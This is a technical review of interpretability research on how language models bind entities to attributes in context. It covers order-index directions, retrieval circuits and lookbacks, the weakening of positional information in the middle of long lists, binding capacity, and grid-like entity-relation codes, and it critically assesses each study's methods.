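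Ordinary steering from the first index to the target index gave similar results. It leaves out the first formula's multiplication of the original coordinate, so the effect doesn't depend on that step. The effect was strongest in layers 7 to 15 of Llama2-7B and peaked at layer 8, where the indices are also clearly visible.

Dai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes a model more sensitive to this direction. The shifts raised the fifth object's logit by up to about 10 in FLoat-7B, compared with about 5 in Llama2-7B. But Dai and colleagues set α to 5 for FLoat-7B, with nearly the same v, so each step was 12.75 instead of 7.5. These larger steps may account for much of the difference. The two models also come from different generations of LLaMA, so they differ in more than fine-tuning.

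### Order, token position and binding

In an ordinary list, a box mentioned later also has a later token position, so the direction might encode position rather than order. Feng and Steinhardt had ruled out a role for position when the model matches activations it has already computed. Dai and colleagues instead changed the texts, so that the model computed the activations at different positions from the start.

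Their most careful control repeats a fixed statement, such as "the PC is in Box Z". One text has two copies of it before the target box, and another has one copy followed by a statement about a different box. The target is in the third statement and at the same token position in both texts, but it is the second distinct box in the text with two copies and the third in the other. The activations still lined up by the index of the distinct box, which also makes it unlikely that the model merely counts statements.

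A second control put filler such as "I will find out that" before the list. The coordinate along the main direction correlated strongly with the index but hardly at all with the length of the filler. This result is narrower, because filler at the start moves all seven boxes by the same amount. It rules out that the coordinate reflects distance from the start of the text, but not distance from the start of the list.

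The third control deals with that gap by inserting a long run of "ah, ah, ah" after the first box. If a step moved the box by a fixed number of tokens, the box would now land among the interjections, and nothing would lead the model to name the second object. Instead, the same steps produced much the same answers as before.

Order is harder to separate from binding, because the two coincide in a list with one object per box. A further test therefore used texts that mention the same things in the same order without putting anything in a box: "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E", and the bell and Box F "are scattered around". The coordinates of objects and boxes with the same index were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than in the original texts. The direction thus mainly encodes order, whether or not the text connects the object to the box.

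It can nevertheless help with binding. One test used seven objects in two, three or five boxes, so that an object's index did not always equal that of its box. Objects were still closer to their own box than to others along the first direction, and a threshold on this distance identified the true pairs better than distances along other PCA directions did. However, the objects in these texts come in the same order as their boxes, so a code for order alone would also put many of the true pairs close together.

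The authors conclude that the order index is the "prototype" of Feng and Steinhardt's binding vector and determines which attribute the model retrieves. The interventions support the claim about retrieval well. The claim about the binding vector is less certain, because the authors infer changes in the tags from the model's answers and do not observe them directly. They also describe the subspace in two ways, as encoding binding IDs in the abstract in the conference record and as encoding order in the full paper.

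One direction is not enough when a box contains several objects. In a short version from March 2025, one box held the first, third and sixth objects. PLS needed more than 20 directions to predict all three objects' places in the order of mention from the box's activation, whereas one had been enough for a single object. The radio with its four countries is a case of this kind, but its relations also differ, so the 2026 work adds a second index for them.

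### The circuit that fetches the object

An index at the box's letter explains an answer only if some later part of the network uses it to find the object. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of LLaMA-7B involved in finding the object. Attention in each layer consists of parallel units called heads, each with its own attention weights. A circuit is a set of heads that together carry out a task.

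The texts put the object before the box ("The apple is in Box F"), while the question reverses them ("Box F contains the"), so the model can't answer just by finding the longest matching string and copying the next word.

To find the circuit, they ran each text alongside a scrambled one with a random question and different objects and letters. They replaced what one head passes to one later component with its value from the scrambled run, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. They first looked for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that feed those, and so on backward. After removing heads that contributed little, they had 72, counting a head again where it belongs to more than one group:

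| Group | Heads | Where it acts | Role when the model answers "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | "F" in the list | Collect information from the statement about Box F |
| Position detectors | 20 | "F" in the question | Pick up where the matching statement is |
| Position transmitters | 7 | Last token of the question | Copy that position to the last token |
| Value fetchers | 40 | Last token of the question | Attend to "apple" and copy it to the output |

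The names for the middle two groups are based on a patching test. The first text puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and ends with a question about Box X. The second puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and ends with a question about Box C. The researchers patch a group's outputs from the second text into the first. If the heads carry the object, the answer should become "computer". If they carry its position, the answer should become "cross", the third object in the first text.

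Most of the position detectors (14 of 20) and transmitters (5 of 7) carried position, while all 40 value fetchers carried the object. The structure readers did not respond to any of the tests and are named only for where they attend.

In these texts, the third object is always at the same token position, so "position" could mean either token position or order of mention. Prakash and colleagues found early evidence that the position is relative to the list. The controls in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* favour order of mention, at least in the models tested.

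To see how well the circuit accounts for the model's performance, the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages and tested what was left on 500 texts. Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by that of the full model. They also tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B:

| Model | Further training | Full model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
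|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, updating few weights | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, updating all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size are a weak baseline. They scored at most 0.01, whereas guessing among the seven objects would score 0.14. They probably scored so low because removing so many useful heads left a network that could not name an object from the list.

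Faithfulness compares the circuit's average accuracy with the full model's, so a circuit with a score of 1.00 could be right on 66 percent of the texts, as the model is, but not on the same ones. The score can also exceed 1. A larger circuit of 175 heads, which the researchers found in Goat-7B, was right 77 percent of the time when they ran it in LLaMA-7B, compared with 66 percent for the whole model. They suspect that some of the heads the circuit leaves out make the right answer less likely.

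The 72 heads are only part of the mechanism. When the researchers removed all the value fetchers, the circuit's accuracy fell to 0, but the full model's fell only to 0.19. Without the position transmitters, the accuracies were 0.02 and 0.23. Other heads must therefore contribute, perhaps only when the usual ones are missing.

### Looking back twice

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed account of retrieval in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They mainly studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, processes stories about what characters believe. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

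The researchers call the mechanism a lookback. The model makes two copies of one piece of information. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to something worth retrieving, the payload. The other, the pointer, ends up at a later token. Attention then connects them:

weight from token t to token s ∝ exp(q·k / √m), with q = W_Q·h_t and k = W_K·h_s

The vector q comes from the activation at the later token, and k comes from the activation at the earlier token. The matrices W_Q and W_K are model weights, and m is the dimension of q and k. If the pointer and address match, q·k is large and attention copies the payload to the later token. The two copies needn't be identical, as long as the matrices map them to similar vectors.

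For the question about Carla and the cup, the proposed steps are as follows:

1. In layers 20 to 34, "Carla" and "cup" carry indices that mark them as the second character and the second object.
2. Attention copies both indices to "coffee", where they form an address. Next to them is the payload, an index marking coffee as the second drink. The evidence for this is strongest in layers 33 to 38.
3. When the model reads the question, pointer copies of the indices for Carla and the cup arrive at the last token by layer 34.
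4. These pointers match the address at "coffee", and attention retrieves the drink's index. This is the binding lookback. From layer 34 to layer 52, the last token holds the information "second drink" but not yet the word.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, the drink's index serves as a pointer in turn. It matches the same index at "coffee", and attention retrieves the word itself. This is the answer lookback.

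To test the fourth step, the researchers wrote a second story with new drinks and with the characters and objects in the opposite order, so that the answer is tea, now the first drink. They then patched the last token's activation from this story into the original. When they patched after layer 56, the answer became tea in all 80 cases, as expected if the word has already reached the last token. When they patched between layers 34 and 52, the answer became beer. Beer is the wrong answer to the original question and does not occur in the second story, but it is the first drink in the original story. The patched activation must therefore have carried "first drink" and not "tea".

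To test the address, they swapped the order of the story's two sentences, then replaced the activations at each drink in the original with those from the same drink in the reversed version. The words stayed the same, but "beer" now carried the indices of the second character and object. The answer switched from coffee to beer, most reliably when they replaced the activations in layers 33 to 38.

In a third test, the researchers swapped the indices at the characters and objects themselves. Under the proposed algorithm, this should not change the answer, because the address and the pointer would both carry the swapped indices and still match. When the researchers froze the activations at the drinks, so that only the pointer could change, the answer switched as predicted.

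A lookback also seems to handle what the characters can see. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, he should know about the coffee. The researchers patched activations from such a story into one where he could not see her, and checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Patching the sentence about visibility worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when they applied both patches together. Two copies that have to match would produce this pattern, because changing only one breaks the connection. Initial evidence suggests that the payload contains the index of the character being watched, but this is less clear.

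The lookback account also helps to explain the experiments with boxes. Dai and colleagues shifted the index at the box's letter in the question, where the pointer would come from. The shifted pointer would match the address of a later object, so the model would answer with that object.

Prakash and colleagues measure success by how often the model's answer after an intervention matches their algorithm's prediction. This is a stricter test than the circuit's faithfulness score because it requires a particular answer in each case. But they used only stories that the model already answered correctly, so their account does not cover its mistakes. The circuit's accuracy, in contrast, included the one-third of texts that LLaMA-7B got wrong.

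The stories are also very small. The first character always uses the first object and the second character the second, so only the addresses (1, 1) and (2, 2) occur. The tests can't show whether the model could distinguish four drinks, one for each combination of two characters and two objects. Two drinks are also an easy test for an order index, which becomes less reliable in longer lists.

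## Retrieval from long lists of bound entities

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of up to 20 groups. A group is the set of words that one clause ties together, such as "Ann" and "pie" in "Ann loves pie". If a model found its answers through order of mention alone, patching in the representation of a different position should redirect the answer anywhere in the list. Patching did so near both ends of the list but mostly failed in the middle, where the models relied more on two other ways of finding the answer.

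### Three ways to get to the tea

In their example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The information the model uses to answer "tea" collects at the last token of the question and could take three forms.

In the positional mechanism, the last token carries the position of Tim's group in the list, 4, and the model retrieves the food or drink from the fourth group. This position is the order index from the experiments with boxes and lookbacks. In the lexical mechanism, the last token carries the word "Tim", and the model retrieves the word grouped with it. In the reflexive mechanism, an earlier step has already found a pointer to "tea", and the model follows it to that word in the text.

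All three lead to "tea", so an ordinary run can't tell them apart. The researchers therefore wrote a second text, in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. They patched the activation at the last token of this question into the run on the original text. Now each mechanism predicts a different answer:

| Mechanism | Last token before the patch | Last token after the patch | Predicted answer |
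|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | group 4 | group 2 | jam |
| Lexical | "Tim" | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | pointer to "tea" | pointer to "pie" | pie |

The reflexive mechanism looks like a detour, but some questions need it because attention only carries information forward. Suppose the question is who loves tea. For the lexical mechanism to work, the activation at "Tim" would have to contain a trace of "tea", and the model processes "Tim" first. A pointer gets around this:

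1. At "tea", attention copies in a pointer to "Tim".
2. When "tea" comes up again in the question, attention finds the earlier "tea" and copies the pointer from there.
3. Attention carries the pointer to the last token.
4. From the last token, attention follows the pointer to "Tim" and retrieves the name.

The patch in the table would make the model answer "pie" whether it carried a pointer to "pie" or the word itself. To separate the two, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word that does not occur in the original. If the patch carried the word, the model should answer "cod". It did not, as expected if the patch carried a pointer whose target is missing from the original text. The model might also suppress words missing from the text, but nothing seems to block "cod", because the model did produce it when the patch was made one layer later, after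 the word had been retrieved.

The researchers found further evidence by blocking attention between particular tokens in the smallest model, on the task with boxes. When the answer came first in its group, they blocked the question word from attending to the same word in the list and to the token after it, in layers 8 to 12, and accuracy fell to 6 percent. When the answer came last, accuracy was still 90 percent even with the question word blocked from attending to any of the listed words, at every layer. So the model can get the lexical signal from the question word alone, but it has to get the reflexive pointer from the list.

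### The blurred middle

The nine models belong to the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and have between 2 and 72 billion weights. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested all nine on two tasks, and two of the smaller models, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-7b, on all ten tasks. In nine tasks, each group has three items, as in "John performed rock music on the piano", and the question supplies two of them and asks for the third. In the tenth task, which involves boxes, each group has two items. For each model, the researchers patched at the last layer where the final token contains the information needed to find the answer but not yet the answer itself.

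With 20 groups, the patched position determined the answer almost by itself when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a middle group, the model gave the item at exactly that position only about 20 percent of the time. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, and they became rarer with distance from the patched position, so the position influenced the answer more than the 20 percent figure suggests.

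Where the index was vague, the other two mechanisms had more influence, and their contributions depended on the answer's position in its group. The reflexive mechanism contributed most when the answer came first, and the lexical mechanism when it came last. Both contributed when the answer was in the middle. The limits of forward-only attention predict this division well.

A longer list is also a longer text, so the researchers repeated the tests on lists of 3 to 19 groups, with enough filler to match the length of a 20-group list. The results stayed close to those without filler, so the blurring depends mainly on the number of groups the model has to distinguish. Probes could easily recognise the first and last groups from their activations, but the middle groups overlapped, and more so in longer lists. The same pattern appeared at the listed words and at the last token, so at least part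 of the blurring is already present in the model's representation of the list.

The pattern appeared in all nine models, although in the Qwen family the positional mechanism became more effective with size. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) repeated the positional test in Gemma-2-2b and sorted the inputs by how well an order index explained the model's behaviour. The well-explained inputs were mostly questions about the ends of the list, while the rest were mostly about the middle. Because Gemma-2-2b is one of the original nine models, this result is stronger evidence that the measurement is reliable than that the pattern generalizes to other models.

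Two other papers suggest that the mixture isn't fixed. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, removing an object from one box also lowered the scores of objects in other boxes, in a pattern that resembled the blurred index. The resemblance largely disappeared when the prompt contained two worked examples. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applied the patch of Gur-Arieh and colleagues to texts with up to eight objects. Models trained only on text relied on position, while those also trained on images mostly matched content.

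### A formula for the mixture

To see how well the three mechanisms together account for the models' behaviour, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote down a formula for the score of the candidate answer in group i:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex(i_L) · [i = i_L] + w_ref(i_R) · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. In the patched example they are 2, 1 and 3. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and a square bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. So "jam" gets the curve's peak value, "ale" and "pie" each get a bonus plus a lower value from the curve, and "tea" gets only a small value from the curve's tail.

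The width of the curve varies along a list of n groups:

σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

With n = 20, the formula has 44 parameters to fit: 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights, one positional weight and the three constants in σ. The data came from Gemma-2-2b on the music task. For each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, the researchers ran 150 patches and averaged the model's probabilities for the 20 candidates. They fitted the formula on 70 percent of these averages and divided the rest between validation and testing.

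They measured agreement as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions p and q with their average m:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

An agreement of 1 means that the distributions are identical, and 0 means that they don't overlap at all.

| Version of the formula | Answer first in group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
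| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Bell curve for position alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| All three, with position exact | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Exact position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for all groups | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The "95% agreement" in the paper's abstract is the average for the full formula. It describes average probabilities over many texts, not the share of the model's answers that the formula predicts. On the same scale, a formula that uses no information about the question gets about 0.5.

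The contrast with earlier accounts is also smaller than the paper's main comparison suggests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues model the earlier view with a formula that puts all the probability on one exact position. This formula scores badly whenever the model's answers spread out, so on average it does slightly worse than assigning equal probabilities. Position alone averages 0.76 when the probability can spread to nearby positions. Order of mention therefore explains a good deal even in lists of 20, but the lexical and reflexive terms clearly add something that this spreading cannot replace.

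The formula reached similar scores, from 0.92 to 0.95, on a second task and in Qwen2.5-7b. It adds the three terms, although the mechanisms affect one another. For example, when the lexical and positional mechanisms point to nearby groups, the lexical peak grows and the positional one shrinks. Leaving out these interactions seems to reduce agreement only slightly. Replacing the bell curve with the model's own measured positional scores raised the agreement in the table's first row by at most 0.02.

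### Filler between the groups

Real texts rarely state 20 facts in a row, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted up to 500 tokens of filler between groups, with remarks such as "this is a known fact" that introduce nothing new to bind. In Gemma-2-2b on the boxes task, the mixture of mechanisms changed little until the text was about ten times as long. Beyond that, the lexical mechanism weakened and the model's answers depended somewhat more on position, although the positional signal became more diffuse. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

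They suggest that this could help explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models retrieve information less reliably from the middle of a long text than from its ends. The explanation is plausible but untested on the documents where the effect was observed. Their filler also contains no competing people or objects, so models can ignore it more easily than most prose.

A model that uses a positional mechanism may not be able to report an item's position. *The Position Curse* (2026) points out that the original work on "lost in the middle" asked for information by its content, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues do the same. *The Position Curse* instead asked models for items by their place in a list, and found that models struggle with the last few items. The internal index is strong at that end of the list, so a model may have an index that is good enough for matching but hard to turn into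 a count.

### How many pairs a model can recall

Patching shows how a model retrieves an answer, but not how many bindings it can handle before its answers become unreliable. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried to measure this limit in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026). Their paper is a September 2026 preprint from a company, Efficient Computation Inc., and is still under review, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues' work appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

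Each of Ravulapalli and Chadha's texts lists K entities with a one-word task for each, then asks for the task of one entity. A trial counts as correct if the right word scores highest among all the possible tasks, so guessing from the whole pool gives 4 percent. Recall normally falls as K grows, and they define capacity as the K at which it is halfway between the model's score with a single pair and 4 percent. For a model that recalls a single pair 96 percent of the time, the halfway point is 50 percent. They measure capacity in two ways. The first, k\*, is the smallest tested K at which recall is below the halfway point. The second, K₅₀, comes from a smooth curve fitted to recall at many values of K.

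In 11 models with at most 3 billion weights, K₅₀ grew with the number of weights N roughly as

K₅₀ = c · N^0.820

with an R² of 0.73. Doubling a model's size would thus multiply its capacity by about 1.8. The uncertainty interval for the exponent, 0.674 to 1.251, allows anything from 1.6 to 2.4. The models come from only four families, and the researchers found the relationship after looking at the data, so it needs testing on new models.

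A broader comparison, which used k\* and included models with up to 12 billion weights, complicates the picture:

| Series | Weights | k\* |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion | 3, 10, 24, 16 |

The largest Pythia model has 29 times as many weights as the smallest but almost the same k\*. The first three Pythia models improve with size, and they are among the 11 models in the fit. The Pythia results conflict with the fit above 3 billion weights, where K₅₀ has not been measured. Across all the models compared, those with older training methods had a median k\* of 3, compared with 16 for newer ones. The two groups also differ in data and architecture, among other things, so the cause of the difference in k\* is unclear.

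A k\* of 3 is not evidence of binding, because a model could reach it by remembering which tasks were on the list but not whose they were. Such a model would be right half the time with two pairs and a third of the time with three, so with a halfway point near 50 percent, its k\* would be 2 or 3. This follows from the definition of k\* and is not a finding of the preprint. The Pythia series may be flat partly because these models are close to that floor.

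Even a low recall curve doesn't show that a model has lost the bindings. Ravulapalli and Chadha illustrate this with a simple formula:

recall = b + (1 − b) · s · a

Here b is the success rate of guessing, s the probability that the model has kept the binding, and a the probability that it can then find that binding. Halving s has exactly the same effect as halving a. Adding 256 tokens of filler before the question roughly halved capacity when measured against the model's original score on a single pair, but hardly changed it when measured against the score on a single pair with the same filler. In some models, most of the apparent loss came from forgetting or failing to find even one pair.

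Capacity measured with single questions also does not show how often a model has every binding right. If a model recalls each of the twelve facts about the boot, the radio and the chair 95 percent of the time, it could have all twelve right in anywhere from 40 to 95 percent of cases, depending on how much its errors occur together. If the errors are independent, the figure is 54 percent.

### Geometry that did not explain the errors

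Ravulapalli and Chadha also investigated why some models can recall more pairs by measuring how many dimensions the activations at the entities' tokens occupy and how much these activations overlap. Across 29 models, those with more dimensions tended to have a higher k\* (a correlation of 0.64). But the models come from ten families, and models in the same family resemble one another. When the researchers compared older and newer training methods using families instead of individual models as the unit of analysis, the difference in dimensions was no longer statistically significant. They had also lost the script that produced the measurements, so they could not check which tokens it had used.

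Each entity comes before its task in the text, so the activation at the entity's token can hold at most an address for a later token to use. The geometry of that activation therefore doesn't measure the binding itself.

They then tested whether overlap predicts which individual questions a model gets wrong. They measured the probability of ranking a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen right answer, where 0.5 is chance. An entity's place in the list alone scored between 0.593 and 0.843 in seven models, and adding overlap improved this by at most 0.005.

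That result supports the idea that position matters, but the errors differ from those Gur-Arieh and colleagues found. Recall was best at the start of the list and did not recover at the end, and a wrong task was no more likely than chance to belong to a neighbour. Ravulapalli and Chadha put 256 tokens of filler between the list and the question, which may have removed the advantage of the last groups. The lack of neighbour errors is harder to explain, but the spread to neighbouring groups may show up mainly when a patch makes the three mechanisms point to different places. In an ordinary run they agree, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the model then answers correctly almost every time.

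### What this implies for an ordered index

Neither study tested a code with one index for entities and another for relations, so the implications for such codes are inferred. If an entity index becomes less precise in the middle of a long list, as a group index does, a model reading about 20 products should make the most errors on the middle ones. Shifting the index to the tenth product and asking where it was designed might then produce the country where the ninth or eleventh was designed. The grids tested so far are too small to show this.

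The boot text would need twelve places in a single sequence, but a grid needs only three places along one axis and four along the other. Two axes of 20 places could address 400 facts. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026), a preprint from October, reports that the address in a question is based on a count of facts rather than entities, and that these addresses crowd together in the middle of a list. If that also holds when each entity has several relations, arranging the facts in a grid may not protect them from crowding.

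A probe could have a high R² despite such blurring. In a list of 20, the labels 1 to 20 have a variance of 33.25, so a probe with a typical error of one place would have an R² of 1 − 1/33.25, or 0.97, even though that error is enough to pick the wrong entity. In a list of three, the same error gives an R² of −0.5. R² values from short and long lists are therefore not comparable, and a long list also needs a measure of how often the probe finds the exact place.

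Steering would also become harder to interpret. In the boot text, each country comes after its product and relation, so a model could find "Brazil" by matching the words "radio" and "designed". If shifting an index in the middle of a long list had little effect, the index might have become less distinct, or the model might have found the country from the words in the question without using the index.

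## Finding a grid of entity-relation cells

In a paper that appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, Dai and colleagues used texts with only three entities each but gave every entity four relations. They looked for an entity index and a relation index in the activations at the attributes, which can contain information about both the entity and the relation.

### Twelve countries and their labels

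The researchers built each text from a table. For the domain of products and countries, they drew three products from a list of 51 objects and twelve countries from a list of 23. A template turned the table into plain sentences, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, rewrote these as a short story, varying the wording but keeping the facts. In the boot story, for example, the chair is "crafted in Sweden" and the radio cannot be sold in Canada "due to restrictions".

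Every country has a label with its entity index first and its relation index second:

| | Boot | Radio | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **manufactured in** | Mexico (1, 1) | Japan (2, 1) | Sweden (3, 1) |
| **designed in** | Jordan (1, 2) | Brazil (2, 2) | Argentina (3, 2) |
| **exported to** | Turkey (1, 3) | France (2, 3) | Australia (3, 3) |
| **banned in** | India (1, 4) | Canada (2, 4) | Spain (3, 4) |

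Dai and colleagues built five domains in this way, with 1,000 stories in each:

| Entities | Relations, in order | Attributes | Attribute words available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | manufactured in, designed in, exported to, banned in | Countries | 23 |
| People | born in, lives in, loves, dislikes | Cities | 20 |
| People | current, dream, previous and disliked job | Jobs | 16 |
| People | spouse, child, teacher, boss | People | 47 |
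| People | created, bought, sold, likes best | Objects | 51 |

Unlike in the texts for the propositional probes, all the attributes in a story are the same kind of word, so the kind doesn't indicate the relation. Every word on the lists is a single token, so each fact has exactly one attribute activation.

### Fitting the two indices

With 1,000 stories and twelve attributes in each, a domain provides 12,000 activations. Dai and colleagues fitted a PLS regression from these activations to the pairs of indices. With two labels, PLS looks for a direction w in activation space and a weighting g of the two indices, both of length 1, that maximise

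Cov(w·h, g·y)

Here h is an activation and y is its label, such as (2, 2) for Brazil. PLS then removes the part of the activations that this direction accounts for and searches for another direction. Each direction it finds is called a component. Finally, a linear regression predicts both indices from an activation's coordinates along the components.

At layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct, the fit was almost perfect with about two to five components, and adding more improved it only slightly. Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model from Alibaba, gave similar results. When the researchers plotted the activations along the first two components, the attributes formed groups in a rough grid, with one direction separating the entities and another separating the relations.

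The fit was best in the middle layers, roughly 10 to 20, and layer 15 was at or near the peak in every domain. The fit was worse at layers 5 and 25. PCA showed the same rise and fall, so the pattern doesn't depend on using the labels to choose the directions. Dai and colleagues connect this pattern with an existing hypothesis that models build up features of the text in their middle layers. A weak signal in the early layers also makes sense because attention needs some layers to bring information about the entity and the relation to the attribute.

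"Low-dimensional" is a loose term here. A flat grid needs two directions, but Dai and colleagues used five for steering and 15 for some comparisons between sets of texts. Even 15 is a tiny fraction of the full 4,096 dimensions. They also found that two directions can't always separate all twelve cells, so the cells may not lie in a plane.

### Chance fits and held-out stories

The paper doesn't mention held-out stories for these main fits, so the R² values may describe the same activations that determined the components. An ordinary regression with 4,096 adjustable weights would reach an R² of about 4,096/12,000, or 0.34, even if the labels were random. PLS with a few components can't exceed the full regression's R² on the same data. Chance patterns could therefore make the fit look somewhat better than it is, but they can't produce an R² near 1. Dai and colleagues also tried random labels,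 which provides a direct check on this.

PCA regression is much less prone to the problem because only its last step uses the labels. With five directions and 12,000 activations, random labels would give an R² of about 0.0004. Dai and colleagues also tried independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the activations vary independently of one another. If they used the common version, ICA adds little, because it first reduces the data with PCA and then chooses new axes within the same subspace. A linear regression fits equally well on either set of axes.

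Another of their experiments did keep the training and test data apart, fitting the projection on texts with one set of entities and testing it on 400 texts with another. Each text described two people in different occupations, such as a nurse and a CEO, and the model was Tulu-2-13B, which Feng and colleagues had used. From the activation at "male" or "female", the projection identified the right person in 95 percent of the texts that matched a gender stereotype and 94 percent of those that went against one, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is good evidence that the entity index carries over to new words, but the experiment didn't test the relation index or a full grid.

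Other papers include held-out tests in their main measurements. For lists of 20 boxes, *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) trained a probe for order of mention on 1,000 texts and tested it on another 1,000, then repeated this eight times with new texts. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* averaged the activations at the end of a question for each order of mention, and used these averages to predict activations for new names and contents. The predictions accounted for 66 percent of the variation between questions about the same text in a Qwen model, 49 percent in a Llama model and 29 percent in a Gemma model.

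Those percentages aren't directly comparable with an R² near 1 because they measure different things. Dai and colleagues predict two indices from the 4,096 numbers in an activation, while *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* predicts the activation from the index. An index can account for only a small part of an activation and still be read from it perfectly, as long as nothing else varies along its direction.

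### Does the fit show order?

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the activations encode the exact numbers 1 to 4 or only their order. They repeated the PLS fit with other increasing sequences as indices, such as 1, 3, 9, 27, where the second entity or relation is labeled 3 instead of 2. PLS predicted the new labels well too, though slightly less well than the original ones. The researchers conclude that the activations preserve the order of the cells without encoding particular numbers.

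The first half of this conclusion is weaker than the second. Any increasing sequence resembles 1, 2, 3, 4 to some extent, so a code that fits one such sequence will partly fit the others. A linear probe can also fit all of them when the code has no order. If each of the four relations has its own direction, unrelated to the other three, the probe can assign any number to a relation by using that number as the weight for its direction.

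The table compares this code with one in which the four relations are evenly spaced along a line. The values follow from the formula for R² and are not measurements from the paper:

| Labels for the four relations | R² if they are evenly spaced on a line | R² if each has its own direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 3, 9, 27 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 1, 4.64, 21.54, 100 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
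| 1, 5, 30, 100 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Dai and colleagues tested the sequences in the first four rows. They did not report testing an out-of-order sequence like the one in the last row, which is the only kind that clearly distinguishes the two codes. Their result does show that the spacing of the labels isn't important. More of the evidence for order comes from their 2024 work with boxes, where PCA arranged the entities by order of mention without any labels, and from what happens when researchers move an activation by one step.

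### The geometry of a grid

The simplest formula for a grid gives every cell a centre z(e, r) in the subspace:

z(e, r) = o + a_e + b_r

Here o is an offset, a_e is the step for entity e, and b_r is the step for relation r. If the steps are even, this becomes

z(e, r) = o + (e − 1)·a + (r − 1)·b

Activations from different stories scatter around these centres. The formula has a testable consequence, which is that the step from one relation to the next must be the same for every entity:

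z(2, 2) − z(2, 1) = z(1, 2) − z(1, 1)

In the boot text, the difference between the centres for Brazil and Japan would equal the difference between those for Jordan and Mexico.

Dai and colleagues describe the cells as a Voronoi diagram, which assigns each point of a plane to the nearest of several centres. They don't give a formula for it. To see how it would work, take o = (1, 1), a = (3, 0) and b = (0, 2), numbers made up for illustration:

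| | Entity 1 | Entity 2 | Entity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relation 1** | Mexico (1, 1) | Japan (4, 1) | Sweden (7, 1) |
| **Relation 2** | Jordan (1, 3) | Brazil (4, 3) | Argentina (7, 3) |
| **Relation 3** | Turkey (1, 5) | France (4, 5) | Australia (7, 5) |
| **Relation 4** | India (1, 7) | Canada (4, 7) | Spain (7, 7) |

The pairs in brackets are now positions in the plane. If a question leads the model to the point z = (4.5, 3.6), the squared distance from z to Brazil is 0.5² + 0.6² = 0.61. The squared distances to France, Argentina and Japan are 2.21, 6.61 and 7.01, and the other centres are farther away, so z lies in Brazil's cell. The boundary with France is the horizontal line at height 4, halfway between the two centres, and the boundary with Argentina is the vertical line at 5.5. Because the steps here meet at right angles, every boundary is horizontal or vertical and the cells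 are rectangles, though the outer ones extend without limit. If the steps met at some other angle, most of the cells would have slanted sides.

Attention compares vectors by dot products and does not measure distances, but it can apply the same rule. Writing c for a centre, the squared distance is

‖z − c‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 c·z + ‖c‖²

The first term is the same for all twelve centres. The nearest centre is therefore the one with the highest score

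s(c) = c·z − ½‖c‖²

which is a dot product plus a bias that depends only on the centre. Brazil scores 4 × 4.5 + 3 × 3.6 − 12.5 = 16.3. France scores 15.5, Argentina 13.3 and Japan 13.1. Without the bias, Spain would win with 56.7 just because its centre is farthest from the origin, whereas its score with the bias is 7.7. A transformer could supply the bias by storing it as one more number at each country, for the question to multiply by a constant. It wouldn't need a bias if all the centres were equally far from the origin.

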